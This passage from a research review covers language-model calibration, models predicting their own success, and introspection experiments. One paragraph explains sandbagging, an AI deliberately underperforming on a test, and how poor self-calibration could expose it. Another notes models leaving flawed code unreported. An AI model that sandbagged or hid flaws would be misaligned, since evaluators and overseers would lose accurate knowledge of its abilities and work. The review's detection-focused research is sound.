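| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were still overconfident, but by much less than the published errors imply. Claude, which mostly followed the instruction, was overconfident by 4.5 points. The volunteers in the IARPA tournament were overconfident by 2.1 points, but they answered different questions and could look things up.

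Nel also concluded that long reasoning harms calibration, largely because GPT-5.2 reasoned at length and had the worst ECE. The misread instruction undermines that conclusion. In Metaculus's spring tournament, all eight models entered in both standard and high-reasoning versions scored better with more reasoning. Metaculus's scoring heavily penalizes misplaced certainty, so extra reasoning can't have made those models' probabilities much worse.

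### Overconfidence in 2026

Newer models are still overconfident on some kinds of questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested six models on predictions about science. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where most of the other models were overconfident. But every model was overconfident on yes-or-no questions and when predicting dates. The models answered only 45% to 52% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, counting both the original and altered versions, so part of this overconfidence may be the hard–easy effect.

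*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives one reason better models may not become better calibrated. Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers. This training penalizes a confident mistake no more than a cautious one, so accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse.

Complete forecasting systems share this weakness to some extent. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He withdrew that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) but observed that AI forecasters are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Researchers continue to develop remedies, such as the method in *CHAIN* (2026), which improved several models' calibration on eight sets of forecasting questions. More evidence may come from the 416 match forecasts,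 each with a stated confidence, in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026).

### What averaging and correction add

Averaging reliably improves on the typical estimate. For the Brier score,

score of the average forecast = average score of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts

Suppose a model makes three estimates of an event's probability, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117. The average forecast, 70%, scores better, at 0.09. Averaging helps more when the estimates disagree more.

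The average of several forecasts can be worse than the best one, so adding weak forecasters can make the average less accurate. In the summer of 2026, the ten best bots together scored −0.26 against the Pros, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08.

Averaging can also make forecasts too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 75%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by three. Together they multiply the odds by nine, which gives 90%, but the average of their forecasts is 75%.

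Platt scaling, the correction that the AIA system uses, can repair this. In terms of odds, the formula is

new odds = c × (old odds)ᵃ

The builders choose a and c to fit past forecasts to their outcomes. With c = 1, setting a = 2 raises a forecast of 75% to 90%, and setting a = ½ lowers an overconfident forecast of 90% to 75%. The right correction depends on the system, which may be why bot makers in Metaculus's spring survey disagreed about whether to make forecasts more extreme. *AIA Forecaster* calls Platt scaling essential for the best performance.

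Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the forecasts as long as a is positive, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025 by 0.016 on average. All of that gain must come from reducing calibration error, so the original error was at least 0.016, equivalent to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened.

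As a simpler safeguard, some builders cap their forecasts, for example at 95%. Under Metaculus's scoring, raising a forecast from 95% to 99% gains about 4 points if the event happens and loses about 161 if it doesn't. In a survey after the fall 2025 season, 38% of the winning bot makers said they used caps, and those who did tended to score higher than other winners.

Like the correction of Cara's forecasts, these corrections require only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, not self-knowledge from the model. The model may still give 90% for an answer that users see at 75%, because a separate formula adjusts its forecasts. If the builders switch to a new model, the old formula may no longer fit, and they will need a record of the new model's forecasts and their outcomes to find out.

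## Whether language models can predict their own success

Language models usually overestimate how often they will succeed, though many can tell easier tasks from harder ones. Researchers have found this with both exam questions and programming tasks that take dozens of steps. Training can make a model much better at judging what it can do, but some training methods make it much worse at the tasks themselves.

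### The first tests

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested both of their measures, P(True) and P(IK), on tasks that included trivia, arithmetic and programming. On P(True), larger models were better at judging whether an answer they had proposed was true. The models also judged an answer more accurately after seeing several other answers they had given to the same question. If a model answers "Lyon" four times and "Paris" once, the four "Lyon" answers are evidence against "Paris".

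For P(IK), the prediction made from the question alone, the researchers collected 30 sample answers to each question. Models trained only on trivia could partly predict which questions they would get right on other kinds of tasks, but their probabilities on those tasks were poorly calibrated. The predictions also changed when the prompt included relevant information. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. When the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, its estimate rose to 78%.

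Neither measure relies on the model stating its confidence. Later studies have mostly asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and the results have been less encouraging.

### Predicting success on programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. The instructions warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

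More capable models weren't generally better at predicting their own success. The researchers ranked the models in each family by their average score on four tests, including the one that supplied these tasks. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as ability rose, and AUROC tended to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed neither trend. But the Claude models' AUROC started low, and most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

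The newest models in that experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) reports a similar test on tasks that an AI agent carries out in a command-line terminal. Each model read the task description and predicted its chance of success before acting. The table shows how far the predictions exceeded the success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Overconfidence, easier tasks | Overconfidence, harder tasks |
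|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

These results confirm that models are overconfident before they start a task. A weaker model fails more often, so it will look more overconfident than a stronger one even if both make the same predictions. This could explain why GLM-5.2, a stronger model, appears to predict its own success better than the two small ones. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

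### Deciding which jobs to take

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave the models a reason to turn work down. Each model played a software contractor that received nine job offers in a row. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned a dollar for a correct program and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. The researchers let the model see its earlier offers, decisions and results, and told it to learn from its failures. They ran 512 of these sequences.

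Half the jobs came from 271 tasks that every model had solved, and half from 193 that none had. (The jobs were adjusted for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.) A model could therefore do well by recognizing which tasks are hard for models in general, without knowing anything specific to itself.

Half the jobs were solvable, so the average profit per offer was

profit = ½ × (share of solvable jobs accepted − share of unsolvable jobs accepted)

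Accepting everything earns nothing, and so does declining everything. A perfect judge of its own ability would earn 50 cents per offer.

Good discrimination isn't enough here. Suppose a model predicts a 95% chance of success on every job it can solve and an 80% chance on every job it can't. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but if it accepts every job with a predicted chance above 50%, it will accept them all and earn nothing.

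The models responded differently to experience. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many jobs as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. It made more money mainly by becoming more selective. Its AUROC didn't improve, meaning it got no better at telling which jobs it could do, and its stated chance of success fell only a little. Profits also rose sharply for the other Claude Sonnet models and for GPT-4.5. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models despite its greater general ability.

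No model fully corrected its overconfidence. Even at the ninth offer, the average predicted success rate of every model was above 50%.

### Were the decisions rational?

A contractor could lose money because it misjudges its chances of success or because it makes poor choices given those chances. Barkan and colleagues found that the models mostly misjudged their chances. Each model quite consistently accepted jobs when its stated chance of success was above a threshold and declined them otherwise. The threshold could depend on how much the model had already won or lost.

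The thresholds also showed how much the models seemed to dislike losing money. At the threshold, a rational contractor is indifferent between accepting and declining. If p is the threshold and u(w) is the value the contractor puts on having w dollars, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model that has won and lost nothing so far accepts only jobs with at least a 70% chance of success. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.3. Losing a dollar is therefore about 2.3 times as bad for this model as winning a dollar is good. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, so a small drop in confidence could make them turn down many more jobs.

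Another possible explanation is that a model discounts its own stated confidence. It might state a 70% chance of success but choose as if the chance were 50%, after its earlier estimates proved too high. It would then make the same choices as a risk-averse model, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. Claude Sonnet 3.5's behaviour fits this explanation, since it came to accept about the right number of jobs while its stated confidence stayed too high. The researchers acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever guides its decisions, although they found that stated confidence predicted the decisions well.

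Overconfidence can also limit some kinds of deception. Safety researchers worry about sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Hitting a target score requires knowing which questions it could answer. Suppose a model is aiming for 50 out of 100 and predicts that it will solve 90% of the questions it tries. It tries 56 and deliberately fails the rest. If it solves only 60% of the 56, it will score about 34. Barkan and colleagues think the models they tested would undershoot by enough to be detected, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly.

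### Confidence during long tasks

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models get better at predicting their own success as they work on a task. They gave five OpenAI models and five Claude models 499 tasks that required fixing problems in real software. A model could take up to 70 steps, such as running a command or editing a file. It estimated its chance of success after every step and again after submitting its work. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than successful repairs.

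Most models' estimates did not improve as they worked, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others, and some did worse.

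The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first as they worked, then fell below its starting value. Their confidence initially rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on those they went on to fail, but it kept rising on the failed tasks until the gap closed. Several Sonnet models distinguished successes from failures much better when they reviewed their submitted work. Someone deciding whether to trust a finished repair should therefore ask for a new estimate rather than rely on the last one the model gave while working.

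*Last Step Matters* (August 2026) also found severe overconfidence during long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. Average confidence then fell, unlike that of the Sonnet models, but at the end it was 65%, still 34 points above the success rate.

Expected calibration error was 46 points halfway through and 34 at the end, almost exactly the same as the agents' overconfidence at each stage. The two measures match only if confidence exceeds the success rate in every or nearly every bin, so the agents seem to have been overconfident whether they stated high or low confidence. Their early confidence also predicted poorly which attempts would fail, so lowering every estimate by the same amount wouldn't have made it a useful early warning.

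An agent with a high AUROC may still be unable to tell when it is going wrong. Most studies compare successes on some tasks with failures on others, so a model can score well just by recognizing hard tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) avoids this by also comparing repeated attempts at the same simulated household chore. In its first few steps, an untrained agent based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.83 when the comparison was between different tasks, but only 0.61 when it was between attempts at the same task.

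Over whole attempts at the same task, the agent's confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.65, while a prediction based only on the number of steps so far reached 0.75.

### Easy and hard questions

Models' overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are, as people's does. Michael and colleagues had eleven models answer several sets of questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. The table compares logic problems from the American law school admission test with reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam. Negative numbers mean underconfidence.

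| Model | Logic: accuracy | Logic: overconfidence (points) | Reading: accuracy | Reading: overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 55 | 84% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 51 | 92% | −6 |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 50 | 93% | −14 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42% | 39 | 98% | −14 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 29% | 38 | 88% | −21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 29 | 95% | −22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 26 | 99% | −16 |
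| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 4 | 94% | −7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 1 | 99% | −6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 1 | 99% | −10 |
| GPT-o3 | 97% | −15 | 98% | −22 |

The seven models that did poorly on the logic problems were overconfident by at least 26 points, while the four that did well were nearly calibrated or underconfident. GPT-4o was more confident on the logic problems (86%) than on the reading questions (79%), although it was much less accurate on them. The logic results cover only the 86 questions to which every model gave a usable answer.

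Exams differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also designed a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the person's age at death, and estimates how likely the guess is to fall within a set margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers used American government life tables to calculate how likely each guess was to be right.

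When the guess had to be within a year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but their real chance of being right was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and their real chance was 92%. Their confidence rose with the wider margin, but less than their chance of being right.

The researchers measured how much each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. A score of 0 means confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and 1 means it doesn't adjust at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was much the same however hard the question was. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17, and the six others averaged 0.73.

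Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. Strong signs of this appeared in at least half of the answers from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.18, showed almost no such signs, so memorization can't explain the whole advantage.

In another set, the researchers showed each model prepared answers, told it that they were its own, and asked how likely each was to be right. Of these answers, 52% were correct. GPT-o3's average confidence was close to that, at 54%, but Claude Sonnet 4's was 96%. Because the models hadn't written the answers, this tests whether they can spot errors rather than whether they know their own ability.

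### Asking for confidence without an answer

Producing an answer may make a model more confident. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice science questions at high school, college and expert level. In one version, a model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In the version the researchers recommend, it read the ten questions and estimated how many it could answer, and answered them only in response to a separate prompt. They also tried the usual method of asking for an answer and a confidence rating together.

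These are the average calibration errors, in percentage points, over nine combinations of subject and level:

| Model | Confidence stated with each answer | Score estimated after answering ten | Score estimated without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because both concern a score out of ten. Estimating without answering reduced the error for all three models, most for Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper says that the method cut GPT-4o's error by 58% compared with the usual method, but its detailed results show that Claude 3 Sonnet's error fell by 58% and GPT-4o's by 43%.

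Most of the benefit came from the harder questions. On college biology, where Llama 3 got 90% right, its error rose from 1.4 points with the usual method to 17.1 with the new one. A model that is right 90% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 10 points on average, so at least some of that error must be underconfidence. The method seems partly to lower models' confidence on all questions, which helps on those they are likely to get wrong but makes their estimates worse on the rest. Only GPT-4o's confidence also became clearly more sensitive to difficulty.

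Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer leaves a model less able to judge it. They also found that models answering as an "expert" stated higher confidence than models answering as a "layman", but were about equally accurate. Stated confidence can therefore reflect how someone in that role might talk, as well as how likely the answer is to be right.

### Training a model to know its limits

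Changing the prompt has limited effects, so researchers have also tried training. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trained six small and medium-sized models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger system.

The researchers had each model try every question five times. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded. For multiple-choice science questions, where a lucky guess is more likely, they required at least three correct attempts. They then compared several ways of teaching the model to predict these labels. In the simplest, the model learned to reproduce the label alone. In two others, it also learned to reproduce an explanation that either it or a stronger model had written. The last method was reinforcement learning, in which the model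 wrote out its reasoning and made a decision, then received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

Training changes the model, so it may no longer be able to solve a question it could solve before. The researchers therefore retested every model's ability after training and judged its decisions against the new results.

Macro F1, the score used for the decisions, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to both choices. A model that can solve 82% of the questions would be right 82% of the time by always choosing to solve them, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.45. The table averages the published results for the six models.

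| Training | Decision score, mathematics | Decision score, science | Ability kept, mathematics | Ability kept, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.48 | 100% | 100% |
| Labels only | 0.48 | 0.39 | 34% | 20% |
| Labels and own explanations | 0.71 | 0.61 | 88% | 88% |
| Labels and a stronger model's explanations | 0.71 | 0.62 | 91% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.64 | 101% | 102% |

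Reinforcement learning gave the best decisions on average without reducing ability, while training on labels alone reduced it the most. In one model the researchers followed closely, training on labels alone made the decisions fit the original labels increasingly well even as the model lost the ability those labels described.

On science questions, the largest model, Qwen3-14B, made better decisions after learning from explanations than after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the average decision score less in science (by 0.16) than in mathematics (by 0.24). Yang and colleagues report that the skill carried over to other subjects and question sets in their tests.

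A model can also get the overall proportion right and still choose the wrong questions. After learning from a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79% of its decisions were correct, so it would have done better to attempt every question. With reinforcement learning, 88% of its decisions were correct.

Deciding before answering was about as accurate as deciding afterward. On mathematics, after reinforcement learning, the same model scored 0.80 when deciding before it answered. Generating five answers and checking how well they agreed scored 0.78 and took much more computation.

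A model may correctly choose "solve" for a question it will probably get wrong on its first attempt. If it has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so many such questions would count as solvable in mathematics. The models also learned to make a yes-or-no choice, so the results show better discrimination but not whether a stated probability would be calibrated.

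### Declining to answer and reporting flaws

System cards, the reports AI companies publish on the tests they ran before releasing a model, include some related evidence about newer models. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

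This could happen without any change in self-knowledge. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and declines to answer any of them. If its developers then train it to answer such questions, it will give about 60 more right answers and 40 more wrong ones, even though its knowledge of its limits hasn't changed. To find out whether self-knowledge has changed, researchers would need to ask the model how likely it is to be right on the same questions before and after the training.

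Anthropic's May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model is less likely than earlier Claude models to leave flawed code unreported. This fits the improvement Barkan and colleagues found across the Claude family, but it too has more than one explanation. The model may notice more flaws, or it may be more willing to mention the ones it notices.

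## Whether models have special access to their own limits

A language model might give itself a 20% chance of naming the winner of an obscure chess tournament because it has learned that most models get such questions wrong. Another model could have learned the same thing. But something in the model's own workings might also indicate that it never learned this name. That would be privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. Yang and colleagues' training experiments can't separate these explanations.

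### Comparing a model with an outsider

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that many later researchers have used. The experimenters record how one model behaves, then train that model and a second model on the same record. Both models then predict how the first will behave in new cases. If the first model's predictions are more accurate, it may be using information that isn't in the record.

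The outsider might also be a weaker predictor overall, so researchers run the test in both directions. If Qwen predicts both itself and Llama better than Llama does, Qwen is the better predictor. Evidence of privileged access requires each model to be the best predictor of itself.

### Predicting which answers will be right

Xiao, Patil and colleagues ran this test on two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026). Each model learned to predict whether its own answers and the other's were correct on MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. When the models could see the answers, Qwen judged both sets more accurately than Llama did. Qwen knows more of the material, scoring 83.5% on MMLU against Llama's 78.3%, so it can spot more mistakes.

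To remove that advantage, the researchers hid the answers. The two models then did about equally well at predicting Llama's successes (77.6% accuracy for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen) and at predicting Qwen's. But a predictor that always said "right" about Llama would have been correct about 78% of the time, so the Llama results can't show that either model had learned to pick out the questions Llama would miss. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that other models, without training, had no advantage in predicting themselves.

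In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) instead measured AUROC, which doesn't reward a predictor for always predicting a correct answer. They trained probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity while it processes a question and predict whether an answer will be correct. A probe predicting Llama's success, for example, could read Llama's activity or another model's. In tests on three small models, reading a model's own activity gave no consistent advantage over reading another model's.

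Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding special access to their own limits. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. If Gemma and Llama usually answer the same questions correctly, signs that Gemma will answer correctly also predict Llama's success. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

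On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success better than another model's activity did, for all three models and all three question sets. On mathematics, it still gave no advantage. One plausible reason is that models differ in which facts they remember, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem.

The advantage on factual questions was small, about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. In a version that added a larger model, the published differences imply that predictions from a model's own activity had AUROCs below 0.6 on these questions. The comparison also puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because signs that Gemma can recall a fact are misleading about Llama on questions where only one of them is right. The result suggests that a model's activity carries some information about its own memory, but it doesn't show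 that the model can use this information when someone asks how sure it is.

### Predicting its own replies

Binder and colleagues found a much larger advantage when models predicted simple features of their own replies. They trained models on 30,000 examples to answer questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" without first writing the response. They then tested the models on new sets of prompts.

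| Model whose replies were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, as we would expect if models have privileged access to themselves. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. In another experiment, the researchers changed how GPT-4o replied by training it on Claude's replies, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

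Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, perhaps by computing a reply internally and then reading off its second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review, which they could not compute in one step. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether hints or objections from a user would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

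A model can also predict its own answer without knowing whether that answer is right. It might predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia, but it needs a fact about Australia to recognize the mistake. Self-simulation could still help if the model can predict how evenly it will divide its probability among several answers. Binder and colleagues propose that a model could use this prediction to state its confidence, but their experiments didn't test that.

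Later attempts to find a self-advantage have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour, and an outsider did as well as the model itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from an outsider that had given the same answers. Some of this advantage may have come from the model seeing the reasoning that led to its answer, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering.

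### Predicting its own habits

People relying on a model usually care less about one reply than about how often it will make a certain kind of mistake. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured such rates for twelve models and model settings on nine tests. One test measured how often, in each exam subject, a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They also asked the models to predict their own rates and calculated how well the predictions correlated with the measured rates.

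| Information given | Model's prediction about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 for an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself gave no advantage over asking it about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. The outside analyst, using the same records, did significantly better than the models, perhaps partly because it was more capable than some of them. But the models also did no better with their own records than with another model's.

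A model can have special knowledge only of habits that differ from other models' habits. One of the nine tests measured how often models answered correctly in each exam subject, so predicting the results is direct self-assessment. Only about 4% of the reliable variation on this test was specific to the model. Models' predictions about themselves correlated with their actual results at 0.43, while the average results of other models correlated with them at 0.83. Someone who wants to know which subjects a model will find hard should therefore check how other models did before asking the model.

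On some tests of AI agents carrying out tasks, by contrast, up to about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so there was plenty for a model to know about itself. The models still predicted their own results poorly, though this may be because they had trouble foreseeing at the start how a long task would unfold. The largest and newest models in the study were not detectably better at predicting themselves, although the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

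Models clearly made more favourable predictions when asked about themselves. Given only a description of the situation, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted higher exam scores for themselves. At least some of their overconfidence may therefore come from describing themselves too favourably, and not only from misjudging a task's difficulty.

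### Choosing when to hand over

A model might be able to act on knowledge of its limits that it can't put into words. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or hands it to a teammate, to get as many right answers as possible as a team. Before the game, the model sees how the teammate did on similar questions. A model that knows its limits should keep the questions it got right in an earlier test and hand over those it got wrong.

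Models could also do this by spotting questions that look hard. Ackerman adjusted for signs of difficulty such as the question's subject and length and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After the adjustment, the correlation between a model's choices and its earlier success was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Choices correlated more strongly with how widely the model's token probabilities had been spread over the possible answers, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. This suggests that the models have an internal signal of uncertainty and make some use of it.

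The signs of difficulty often influenced the models' choices as much as their own uncertainty did, and sometimes misled them. Several models were more likely to hand over questions with numerical answers, even though they answered those questions more accurately than average. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better with the teammate than either would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

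The game shows that some models use information beyond the signs Ackerman adjusted for, but outsiders might have this information too. Ackerman didn't have other models predict which questions each player would get wrong. Since the models in Ashuach and colleagues' experiments mostly got the same questions right and wrong, an outsider might have made many of the same choices as the player.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model learns that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and must choose a different one without seeing the first. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered. Many models changed their answers more often in this game than when told that the earlier answer had been lost. Some could have done this by choosing more randomly, but the alternative explanations Ackerman considered didn't account for the results of three OpenAI models. Even the best models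 changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

### Noticing an injected thought

Other researchers have changed a model's internal state directly to see whether it detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a Claude model, added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

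Someone reading only the conversation could not have known about the injection. In successful cases, the model reported it before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. The report also depends on an internal state that the researcher controls, so Lindsey's experiment is stronger evidence for some kind of privileged access than the games are.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injected thought in up to 54% of trials, depending on where in the network they injected the concept, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Neither model reported an injected thought when there was none. The models seem able to detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. *Mechanisms of Introspective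 Awareness* (2026) supports this by tracing detection and naming to largely separate parts of the network.

At many of the injection points, Qwen was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought, so some of the apparent detections may have occurred because the injection made Qwen more likely to say yes to this kind of question. At the best injection points, however, it detected its own injected thoughts more often than it gave false answers to any of the comparison questions.

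These experiments show that a model's reports can depend on its internal state, but not that models can sense when they are about to give a wrong answer. Unlike Lindsey's intervention, a gap in a model's knowledge doesn't add an unusual pattern to its activity, and the model may process a false memory much like a true one.

### Foreseeing where its forecasts will disagree

A model that forecasts the same event several times will often give different reasons and probabilities. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict what these forecasts will disagree about. The paper defines a crux as a factual question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion.

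For 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, researchers gave the model GPT-5.4 nano three scouting reports on each team. The model first predicted the cruxes from all six reports. It also made nine forecasts of each game, each based on one report per team. The researchers then had the model compare every pair of forecasts and list the factual questions on which the two differed.

The researchers compared the predicted cruxes with the actual ones by taking 25 of each for every game and grouping those about the same fact. They measured overlap as the share of groups containing both kinds, then compared it with the average overlap after randomly shuffling the "predicted" and "actual" labels.

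For example, suppose a model predicts two cruxes about free throws, but its forecasts actually split on two questions about turnovers. These form two groups, and neither contains both a predicted and an actual crux, so the overlap is zero. If we shuffle the four "predicted" and "actual" labels, both groups are mixed in four of the six possible arrangements, so the average overlap is 67%.

| Events | Actual overlap | Overlap with shuffled labels | Events below their own shuffled overlap |
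|---|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 |
| 15 Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% | 13 |

Scoring below the shuffled labels means that the predicted cruxes were systematically different from the actual ones. For one game, the model predicted that its forecasts would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive, but one of the actual cruxes was how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. The score doesn't mean that the model did worse than someone guessing at random. A person who named irrelevant questions, such as the one about free throws, would also score below the shuffled labels.

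The actual cruxes were also more specific. About 91% stated a value, such as a turnover rate, compared with 32% of the predicted ones. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the difference between the actual and shuffled overlap shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the shuffled overlap fell. The actual overlap stayed at about 17%, so vagueness doesn't explain the whole mismatch.

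The Metaculus events can't show whether a model has special access to its own limits, because one model made the forecasts and another predicted their cruxes. GPT-5-nano forecast each event 29 or 30 times, running new web searches each time, while the larger GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes from the question alone. Some of the actual cruxes for whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy concerned a rival airline's restructuring, which GPT-5-nano had found online. GPT-5.4 could have predicted those cruxes only if its training data had covered the restructuring.

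The basketball games are a fairer test, although some disagreements probably came from differences between the scouting reports. In another experiment on the games, Reber and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3 32B predict the cruxes of their own forecasts and of each other's. The models failed to foresee their own disagreements. Being the forecaster helped by only about one percentage point on average, and the advantage was statistically significant in just two of six comparisons.

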